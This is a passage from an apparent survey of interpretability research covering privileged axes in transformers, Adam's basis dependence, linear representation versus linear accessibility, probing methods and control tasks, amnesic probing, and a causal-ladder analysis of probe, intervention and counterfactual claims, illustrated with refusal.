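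Normalisation can also single out a direction. An older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries from every entry, which removes the activation's component along (1, 1, …, 1). That direction is native because the architecture treats it differently from all others, but it lies on no axis, and the layers that read the stream never receive what is stored there. So a native direction need not represent anything. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, after which the rotation argument applies again. However, *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the argument fails if the network normalises a layer's output and scales each coordinate by its own learned number before adding the result to the stream.

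Trained networks favour the axes of the residual stream, even in the more usual designs, where nothing in the finished network's computation should favour them. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. If features pointed in random directions, each would contribute only about 1/√d of its size to any one of d coordinates, or about 3 per cent in the 1,280-coordinate model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah examined. In a typical layer of that model, however, 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values.

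The researchers measured the effect with kurtosis, which is 3 for numbers that follow a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. Randomly oriented features should give a kurtosis of about 3. The trained model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated them at random.

To find the cause, they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, but the extreme values remained. To test whether rounding errors were responsible, they trained a model in which every layer read from and wrote to the stream through its own random rotation. This model learned as well as the ordinary one, and the extreme values nearly vanished, so a transformer evidently doesn't need special axes in its residual stream. The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the method that most developers use to adjust a network's weights during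 training. Adam scales the step for each weight according to the typical size of that weight's past gradients, so it works coordinate by coordinate.

In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus tested whether Adam causes this effect by training a small language model (12 million parameters) in two ways. Under Adam, the model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. Under ordinary gradient descent with momentum, which treats all directions alike, it stayed near 0, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam does cause the effect, at least in a model of that size.

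Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives the mathematical reason. Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries of a rotated vector is not the same as rotating the squared entries. Singh trained pairs of transformers that started out computing the same function and differed only by a rotation inside their attention heads. Each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam the matrices that determine what their heads attend to differed by 56 per cent. The choice of coordinates can also affect how well a network learns. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers worse after a random rotation of the whole parameter space.

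Training with Adam makes the axes of the residual stream differ from other directions, but one can then rotate the network without changing anything it does. The axes therefore play no special part in the finished network's computation, so they give little support to a realist who wants native directions to explain behaviour.

### Axes that recur and axes that mean something

An unusually large coordinate need not represent anything. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) asked whether the axes carry information, and distinguished two ways an axis could be special. It could recur across systems, so that a unit in one model responds to the same sentences as a unit in another, or it could carry interpretable content, such as whether a noun is plural. Neither property implies the other, since two models might share an axis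 that nobody can interpret, and one model might have a "plural" axis that no other model shares.

They studied the residual streams of 12 models from six families: GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and Mamba, which is not a transformer. To compare two models, they recorded both models' activations on 627 sentences. Using some of the sentences, they matched each unit in one model with the single unit in the other whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They then measured each pair's correlation on the held-out sentences and averaged over units.

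They repeated this after rotating one model's activations at random, and again with the best rotation they could find. A rotation changes the axes but preserves all the distances between activations. If the original axes were arbitrary, they would match no better than randomly rotated ones. If the original axes were "fully canonical", as de Varda and colleagues call it, no rotation could improve the match.

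The results fell in between. Across comparisons of Pythia-160M with the other models, the average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small but appeared in all 12 pairs. In one pair, both models were Pythia-160M, trained from different random starts. Their correlation on the native axes was somewhat higher, at 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as in the other pairs.

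They also compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, matching each small region of the brain's language network to a single unit. Random rotation lowered the correlation by about 17 per cent in one experiment (from 0.065 to 0.054) and 27 per cent in the other (from 0.071 to 0.052). All 12 models showed the drop in both experiments. The correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. Even in the regions selected for reliability, the correlations between sessions were only 0.089 and 0.131.

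The content comparison matched units to word endings, grammatical correctness, category membership (whether caterpillars are insects or gems), and people's ratings of the sensory and emotional qualities of words. The native axes matched these features better than random axes did, by 0.018 to 0.054 on average depending on the kind of feature, though not in every model. A linear readout of these features also relied on fewer units in the native coordinates than after random rotations.

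The best rotation did much better than the native axes on the other models and on the linguistic features. A single rotation, fitted to all 16 feature tasks, reached average correlations between 0.58 and 0.78. The gap was smaller for the brain data. With all language regions included, the native axes scored about a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one. De Varda and colleagues conclude that the axes are "partially canonical".

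This result gives realists modest support. It refutes the view that the residual stream's axes are wholly arbitrary in trained models, but random axes recover more than nine tenths of the correlation between models. The measurements are also averages over many units, so they don't establish that any particular axis represents a particular feature. The best rotation doesn't support realism either, because the researchers chose it to fit their list of features. It shows that single directions off the axes can express those features well, which is a finding about how readable the features are.

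In pairs of Pythia models of five sizes, the average preference for the native axes grew during training from 0.003, which was indistinguishable from zero, to 0.014. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may lead some coordinates of the residual stream to take most of their input from a few MLP neurons. Those neurons have privileged axes, so the coordinates' axes could become privileged too. The researchers have not tested this explanation.

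*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to contradict them. McCann, an independent researcher, trained a sparse autoencoder on one of nine versions of Pythia-70m with different random starts. When applied to the others, it usually reconstructed activations from the deeper layers worse than guessing the average would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between two models, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix, which rotates nothing, was 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation of 512 dimensions.

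But the distance from the identity can't show whether axes recur. For an orthogonal matrix R in d dimensions, the squared distance is 2d minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries. If two models had exactly the same axes in a different order, with none in its old place, the diagonal entries would all be zero and the distance would be √1024 = 32, the same as for a random rotation. McCann also measured the distance to the nearest reordering, which was 29.6, and attributes the lower figure to the search for the best match. Such a test could easily miss a preference as slight as the one de Varda and colleagues report.

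In both studies, most of what separately trained models share does not lie on their axes. McCann's result gives some support to realism about directions, since a dictionary from one model works on another after a rotation. The support is limited because individual entries responded rather differently in the two models even after the rotation, with average correlations of 0.25 to 0.44. The result also leaves open whether a different dictionary would have transferred equally well.

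### Do linear interfaces force features into directions?

Even if the axes don't single out directions, the weights might. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture of a transformer makes linear structure necessary. Its parts pass information to one another through linear interfaces. These include the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the part of an attention head that copies information from one position to another. They argue that any feature that passes through such an interface must occupy the same subspace in every context.

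They define a feature f as a function that assigns a value to each context c, where a context is a text and a position in it. A feature is *communicable* if it meets two conditions. At least two different contexts must share a value of it, and the value must be recoverable through a linear interface. For the unembedding matrix, this means that there is a fixed list of numbers φ and some function g such that

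φᵀW_U h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

According to their theorem, every communicable feature f has a fixed subspace that contains the part of h(c) relevant to f for every context c.

The proof combines φ and W_U into one vector, w = W_Uᵀφ, so that the condition becomes w · h(c) = g(f(c)). If two contexts have the same value of f, their activations have the same projection onto w and can differ only at right angles to it. Saurez and colleagues split each activation into a relevant part, which has the activation's full projection onto w, and a remainder at right angles to w. The subspace is the span of the relevant parts.

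The definition should require g to give different numbers for different values of f. Otherwise, if φ consists of zeros and g always gives zero, the equation holds for every feature, including whether the text has an even number of letters.

With that repair, the definition already includes most of the theorem's conclusion. It requires one fixed vector w to read the feature correctly in every context, which immediately implies that the information w reads lies along a line that doesn't change with context. This would be true of any system whose states are lists of numbers, not just transformers.

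The unembedding matrix does almost nothing to narrow down the possible directions. Saurez and colleagues give 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions as typical sizes. Unless the columns of such a matrix are linearly dependent, every vector in the space equals W_Uᵀφ for some φ. The matrix therefore singles out no direction, and the analyst chooses φ. An attention head is more restrictive, because it usually copies information through a much smaller space.

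The architecture forces features into directions only if any feature the network uses must be linearly decodable, and linear interfaces don't guarantee this. No single neuron can detect the earlier example, "exactly one of the two", when the stream holds x₁ and x₂ as its two coordinates. But one MLP neuron can compute x₁ − x₂ and another x₂ − x₁, each replacing a negative result with zero. Their sum is 1 if exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. Both neurons read the stream linearly, and the network can use the result, although no fixed vector decodes the feature from the stream they read. Saurez and colleagues could reply that only x₁ and x₂ pass through the interface, but this makes the claim true by choosing which features to count. They acknowledge that their argument may not cover features that work through non-linear gating, such as those that determine where a head attends.

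The proof doesn't determine the direction in which the network stores a feature, even if the feature is linearly decodable. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (3, 4), the reading is 5. The relevant part could be (3, 4) with no remainder, or it could be (5, 2.5) with the remainder (−2, 1.5), which is at right angles to w. The proof's claim that this split is unique holds only if the relevant part must also point along w. The argument therefore identifies a probe vector, which may differ from the representation vector that the network adds.

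Their experiments are more informative than the theorem. They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with a small MLP. The network reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, a solution known from earlier work on such tasks, and the probe succeeded in exactly those runs. Training evidently doesn't always produce linearly readable answers when no later layer has to read them linearly. An accurate network with an ordinary linear output layer must have linearly readable answers just before that layer, because the layer is a linear readout. The architecture therefore gives a reason to expect linearity at the end of the network, but a much weaker reason to expect it for variables in the middle.

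Saurez and colleagues also propose a way to find directions without labelled examples. They reason that if a network represents France as a direction, its activation for the word "France" should point roughly in that direction. In Llama-3-8B, using the activations for class names alone, the best attention head sorted descriptions of animals into six classes with 84 per cent accuracy. In GPT-2 small, the best head reached only 25 per cent, when guessing would give about 17. The Llama result suggests that a word and descriptions of what it names often share a direction, and that an analyst can find this direction from the network's activation for the word, though the analyst must still choose which words to try.

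## Stored linearly and readable linearly

Many papers treat a feature's probe vector and its representation vector as the same vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes them by splitting the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. It treats a feature as a function that gives each text a number, such as how happy the text is, so features exist independently of any network. Suppose there are m features, with values z₁, …, zₘ for a given text, and let h be the activation vector.

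- *Linear representation* is a claim about storage. Each feature i has a fixed representation vector aᵢ, and h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ.
- *Linear accessibility* is a claim about reading. Each feature i has a fixed probe vector bᵢ, and bᵢ · h differs from zᵢ by less than some error ε on every text in a stated set.

### Two vectors for "cat"

Suppose a network has two features, cat and happy, with representation vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). For a text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1, the activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The probe vector (1, −0.75) reads cat correctly, since 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, and (0, 1.25) reads happy correctly, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Projecting the activation onto the cat vector itself gives 2.6, which is 0.6 too high because of interference from happy.

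The cat probe avoids this interference because it is at right angles to the happy vector (1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0). The probe's direction therefore depends on how the network stores happy as well as cat. If the network stored happy along (0, 1) instead, the correct probe for cat would be (1, 0), even though the network would store cat exactly as before.

The difference matters for steering too. Adding the representation vector (1, 0) to the activation raises cat by 1 and leaves happy unchanged. Adding the probe vector (1, −0.75) raises cat by about 1.56 and lowers happy by about 0.94. Someone who trained a probe to detect cats and then steered with it would therefore also make the text less happy.

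A realist can say that the representation vector and the probe vector are both facts about the network. The network writes cat along the representation vector, and the probe vector gives the weights that a later neuron needs if it is to respond to cats and ignore happiness. If the realist has to call one of them the cat direction, the representation vector is the better choice. It stays the same when the network stores another feature differently, and it is sometimes the only one of the two that is unique. In a space with a third dimension that neither feature uses, the probe vector (1, −0.75, t) reads cat equally well for every number t, while the cat vector can only be (1, 0, 0). But this answer assumes that we already know which features the network has. The projection of 2.6 is wrong as a reading of cat, but it is the correct value of another variable, cat plus 0.6 times happy, and the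 activations alone don't show which of these is the network's own variable.

Common methods estimate different vectors. Subtracting average activations estimates a representation vector, if the two sets of texts are otherwise alike, while training a linear classifier estimates a probe vector. In the cat example, these vectors are 37 degrees apart even without noise, so this difference may explain some of the disagreement among the five sentiment directions of Tigges and colleagues. Garg and colleagues mention a similar confusion about sparse autoencoders, where people are unsure whether the encoder or decoder weights are the "true" feature vectors. On their account, the encoder weights are probe vectors and the decoder weights are representation vectors. Lee and colleagues describe a proposal, the causal inner product, that redefines angles to unify reading with intervention.

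### Linear storage without linear reading

In the cat example, linear representation and linear accessibility both hold, but in superposition features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three colours stored in two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). These vectors add up to zero, so any probe vector's readings for pure red, pure green and pure blue also add up to zero. A perfect probe for red would read 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. Every probe vector for red is therefore wrong by at least a third for at least one colour.

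Yet the activation determines the colour exactly, provided that no colour mixes more than two of the three primary colours and no amount is negative. The point (0.5, −0.87), for example, can only be one part red and one part blue, because every other mixture that gives this point breaks one of these rules. Without the limit of two, some colours would share an activation. For example, a dark red and a medium salmon, which contains all three primary colours, both have the activation (⅓, 0).

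### What each claim costs in dimensions

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d a layer needs to hold m features when at most k of them are non-zero in any one text. Classical results on compressed sensing show that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if the decoder can be non-linear. The decoder picks, from all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable representation vectors, this recovers every value exactly.

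For a linear decoder, they assume that each feature value lies between −1 and 1 and require every reading to be within ε of the true value. They prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and that on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k) are necessary. "On the order of" leaves out a constant factor, which in the linear case depends on ε. The table shows what happens when k doubles from 10 to 20 with a million features. It uses natural logarithms and sets the constants to 1, so only the growth is meaningful.

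| Dimensions, up to a constant | k = 10 | k = 20 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for a non-linear decoder: k log(m/k) | 115 | 216 | 1.9 times |
| Necessary for a linear decoder: (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 | 1,445 | 2.9 times |
| Enough for a linear decoder: k² log m | 1,382 | 5,526 | 4 times |

In every row, the number of dimensions needed depends on the total number of features only through its logarithm. A layer can therefore hold exponentially many features relative to its dimensions, even if a linear probe has to read each one. It needs many more dimensions when many features are active at once.

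In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once. They get about 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical transformer has 4,096, which they note is enough for non-linear recovery but far too few for linear recovery. However, they set the unknown constants to 1. The lower bound also holds only if ε is larger than √5 × k^1.5/√m, which is about 2.2 for these numbers. An error that large is useless for features between −1 and 1. The comparison illustrates how the formulas grow, but it doesn't establish that 4,096 dimensions are too few for linear recovery.

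### Why interference adds up

The reading that probe i gives is

bᵢ · h = z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(bᵢ · a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ · aₘ)

The term with aᵢ should supply the value zᵢ, and the other terms are interference. Up to k of these can be non-zero, and in the worst case they all have the same sign. Their total stays below ε if each overlap bᵢ · aⱼ is below ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is less than ε/k when d is more than k²/ε². The square comes from this condition, and the factor log m comes from requiring small overlaps for all pairs of features at once.

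The lower bound shows that no other choice of vectors does much better. If there are too few dimensions, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that overlaps by more than ε/k. A counting argument then shows that some probe overlaps this much with 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so a text with exactly k of the features in that same-sign group produces an error above ε. A non-linear decoder avoids this limit because it can estimate all the features together. For example, it can estimate how happy the text is and subtract happy's contribution before reading cat.

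Garg and colleagues prove that a neuron's bias and non-linear activation function hardly help to read a feature in the worst case. Their proof covers features that are either present or absent, and activation functions that never turn a larger input into a smaller output. If the weighted sum is sometimes higher without the feature than with it, no such function can put the readings in the right order.

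On average, though, a non-linear step can help a great deal. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two sparse features that share one dimension, which can be pictured as pointing in opposite directions along a line. As the features become rarer, a decoder that replaces negative numbers with zero reads both almost perfectly, whereas the best linear decoder leaves half the variance of each unexplained. This is compatible with the theorem because the theorem covers every combination of features, while texts in which both features occur are too rare to affect the average much.

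Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, also does not require linear reading to succeed on every combination. If the representation vectors are random and the k active features are fixed in advance, on the order of k log m dimensions are enough for linear reading to be accurate with high probability. This is because positive and negative interference largely cancel, so the total grows like √k instead of k. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for readouts that end in a non-linear step. With suitable vectors, such a readout can identify about d/log m active features if the features are random, but only about √d if it has to work for every combination.

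Real texts fit neither case exactly, because features don't combine at random. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions. The interference between them helps when the two occur together, as they usually do, but is unhelpful in a text about Christmas in July.

A probe can therefore do perfectly on familiar combinations and fail on new ones, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues warn. In the three-colour example, suppose a researcher trains a probe for red on equal mixtures of red with green and of green with blue. A probe that uses the difference between the two activations as its direction, with the boundary halfway between them, separates the two mixtures perfectly. But an equal mixture of red and blue, which was not in the training data, falls exactly on the boundary.

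### Features need not be at right angles

Garg and colleagues show that linear storage and linear reading don't require unrelated features to have directions at right angles to one another, though networks are commonly said to represent them that way. In one example, the vectors c₁, …, cₘ, a* and b* have length one and are nearly at right angles to one another. The representation vectors are aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a*, and the probe vectors are bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b*.

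Any two representation vectors now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, because they share the large component 3a*. Any two probe vectors are equally similar. But a feature's representation vector and its own probe vector have a similarity of only about 0.1. The probes still work, since bᵢ · aⱼ is close to cᵢ · cⱼ, which is 1 for the same feature and nearly 0 for different ones. Each probe vector mainly needs to be nearly at right angles to the *other* features' representation vectors.

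In their proof, this freedom multiplies the number of dimensions that guarantees a given accuracy by (1 + 3)⁴ = 256. If no vector can be longer than one and the permitted error shrinks to zero, each feature's two vectors coincide and different features are at right angles, as in the familiar picture. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) notes that separate probe vectors can still recover concepts with very similar representations, but that recovery becomes sensitive to noise. If the cat and happy vectors were only 6 degrees apart, the shortest exact cat probe would be about ten times as long as the cat vector and would magnify noise along its direction by the same factor.

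A high similarity between two representation vectors is thus weak evidence that the network treats the features as related, and a low similarity between a probe and a difference of averages doesn't show that either is wrong.

### Information that is present and information that is easy to get

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers shouldn't restrict themselves to linear probes. In their view, the aim of probing is to measure mutual information, which is how much knowing the activations reduces one's uncertainty about a property, such as whether a word is a noun. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complicated it is.

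They then showed that this aim is less interesting than it sounds. Processing can never add information about a property, and reversible processing loses none. As long as different sentences produce different activations in BERT, an early language model, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from the activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, whatever BERT learned in training. A perfect probe would teach us only about the language, not the network. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, report that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". An unlimited decoder might identify objects from signals in the retina, but that wouldn't show that the retina recognises objects.

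Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how *easily* one can extract information. Their own measurements support this. In six of eleven languages, their probes got slightly less information about parts of speech from BERT than from simple word vectors that ignore context. BERT's representations can't actually contain less of this information, so the gap must reflect how hard it is to learn a good probe from limited data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) shows formally that processing can increase the information available to a learner with limited data, because it can put existing information into a more useful form.

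Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure the effort. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, and Alice sends Bob the correct labels in as few bits as possible. She sends them in batches. After each batch, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe soon predicts well and the message is short.

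They tested this on ELMo, another early language model, with real part-of-speech labels and with a control task in which every word has a randomly chosen label. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels, at 96.3 per cent against 93.7. But the message was longer for the random labels, as it should be, at 302 kilobits against 173. In a second experiment, a probe for parts of speech reached 95.7 per cent on a version of ELMo with random weights above the lowest layer, and 97.8 per cent on the trained model. The message was 294 kilobits long for the random version and 192 for the trained one, so accuracy alone showed little of the difference that training made.

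Information can be easy to extract without being linearly readable. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) modified a probe that applies a linear transformation to BERT's activations, so that the distance between two words approximates how far apart they are in the sentence's grammatical tree. They replaced the ordinary distance with one that levels off for distant words, which makes the probe non-linear without adding parameters. The new probe recovered a larger share of grammatical links in all six languages they tested, with increases from 58.0 to 62.8 per cent in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 per cent in Tamil. However, it was the best at ranking all the distances in only two of the six.

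White and colleagues suggest that their nonlinear probe works because its formula resembles the one BERT's attention heads use to compare words. If so, the grammar is stored in a form that suits attention heads but not linear probes. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the activations came from BERT's last layer, which no attention head reads. They reply that each layer passes on most of its input unchanged, so the last layer should resemble the earlier ones.

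### Linear readout as a stand-in for usability

Neuroscientists have their own reason for preferring linear decoders: a linear decoder is meant to imitate the next brain area. If it can extract a feature, the next area should be able to use that feature with little further computation. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) give three reasons for caution. First, some recordings cover the whole brain, and no single area receives input from all of it. Second, neurons probably receive input from few others and combine the signals non-linearly. Third, a linear decoder can exploit patterns that no neuron could, such as accidental differences between the small regions that a brain scanner measures. The linear test can therefore be both too strict and too lenient. Ivanova and colleagues recommend grading decoders by complexity, for instance by description length,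 instead of dividing them into linear and non-linear.

In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova and colleagues add that most steps from layer to layer in language models are non-linear, so a linear probe doesn't faithfully imitate them. The argument is still stronger for transformers than for brains, because we know that an MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, as a linear probe does. A single neuron could therefore detect a linearly accessible feature. But the network can also use features that aren't linearly accessible, as the example of "exactly one of the two" showed.

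### What a linear probe leaves open

A network can represent a feature linearly without making it linearly accessible, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the network lacks directions. In the Othello network that Lee and colleagues describe, for example, whether a piece is black depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on which colour that player has. Combining these two facts gives the same "exactly one of the two" pattern. Probes for colour did poorly, although the network held "mine" and "yours" in an almost perfectly readable form.

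A successful probe doesn't guarantee linear storage either. Suppose a network stores a value x as the activation (x, x²). The probe vector (1, 0) reads x perfectly, but the network doesn't store x by adding multiples of a fixed vector. Raising x from 0 to 1 changes the activation by (1, 1), while raising it from 1 to 2 changes it by (1, 3). Adding (1, 1) again to raise x from 1 to 2 would produce (2, 2), a state the network never reaches by itself. The probe would read 2, as intended, but a later layer that relied on the second coordinate would receive 2 instead of 4. Garg and colleagues leave open the question of when linear reading is possible without linear storage.

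For the pragmatist, a probe that works on the relevant texts is already a partial success. A realist who wants to show that the network stores a feature as a direction also needs to test whether changing the feature, with everything else held fixed, always moves the activation by the same vector. The sentiment experiments of Du and colleagues come close to this test, and in them the shared direction accounted for less than a third of the typical movement.

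Linear accessibility also doesn't show that any part of the network reads the feature. A layer can make exponentially many features linearly accessible, but Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with d₂ neurons contains only d₂ linear probes. Most of the features that a researcher could read from the first layer therefore can't have their own neuron in the next.

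## Readable information and information the network uses

A linear probe can succeed without revealing much about the network. The probe may have learned the task from its training examples. Researchers try to detect this with control tasks. The probe may also read information that the network contains but never uses. Checking for this requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

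### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label control task that Voita and Titov later used. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these tags in training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

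On ELMo's lowest layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its high score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on tags that mean nothing. On the next layer up, a linear probe was slightly less accurate, at 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4, so the two measures rank the layers differently. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because individual words are easier to recognise from the lowest layer.

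That suggestion points to a weakness in the method. If a layer makes words easy to recognise, a good score on the random tags partly reflects the layer and not just the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own probe scored 74.5 per cent on random tags. The score made the probe look unselective, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite.

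Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

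Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that a representation encodes a property. Even if it does, the network may not use that information.

### Removing what a probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a piece of information by deleting it. They trained a linear probe to read a property from BERT's last layer, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Because removing any directions might hurt BERT's predictions, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

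BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly before the deletions. The figures below are percentages, except for the number of directions removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
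| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The probes could read phrase boundaries well, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's word prediction. Deleting coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random directions, and accuracy recovered when Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct part of speech separately and retrained the output layer. This is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative because the test removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing almost any 738 would ruin its predictions.

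The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In these tests, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and deleting phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries only in earlier layers, even though a probe could still read them from the last one. The method deletes only what a linear probe can read, so a network that stores a property in some other form might still use it.

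The number of directions removed makes it hard to speak of *the* part-of-speech direction. Each round removed at most one direction for each of the 12 coarse tags, and probes failed only after 22 rounds. Stopping after one round would have left most of the readable information in place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that single-direction ablation is not a necessity test.

### Refusal on three rungs

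Joshi and colleagues sort such evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Pearl described these as rungs of a ladder, because evidence for an answer on one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues' main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

On the rung of association, the researcher asks whether activations at some layer predict refusal. A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode something else, such as the topic of the request, that affects both these activations and the refusal.

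In an intervention experiment, the researcher replaces or shifts the activations at one layer and measures how often the model refuses. If the rate changes, the researcher can conclude that intervening at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network might produce refusals just as well. It also doesn't show that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

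A counterfactual question concerns a single case. For example, if a jailbreak worked on a particular prompt, one could ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. A correct answer supports a claim only about that run. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a model of how the relevant variables depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. More interesting claims are harder to verify. To test whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, for example, a researcher has to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm and nothing else. The realist and the pragmatist disagree about this.

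Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the rung of each claim's wording with the rung of the method behind it. The wording was stronger than the method could support in 53.5 per cent of the claims that could be scored. The gap was two rungs in 12.4 per cent, typically because a paper had trained a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something.

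These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did the initial coding under human oversight, and when seven language models classified the same claims, their agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The coding also treated "may encode" as equivalent to "encodes". The share falls to 47 per cent without the claims whose gap rested only on a conventional verb or on the word "the", and it was 41.9 per cent when Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the coding with a fixed prompt. The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes", the verb that matters most. Its coding rules treat the word as a counterfactual claim, while its checklist for researchers treats it as a claim about association. Many of the gaps would shrink or vanish if the coding followed the checklist. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study concerns wording and doesn't show that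 the findings are unreliable.

### Steering that works on average

Steering is an intervention, so it can show more than a probe can, but its average effect can hide a lot of variation. Tan and colleagues found that steering Llama 2 7B Chat worked well for only some behaviours, and that on some prompts it had the opposite of the intended effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the reason in 36 of these behaviours. The steering vector for each was the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't.

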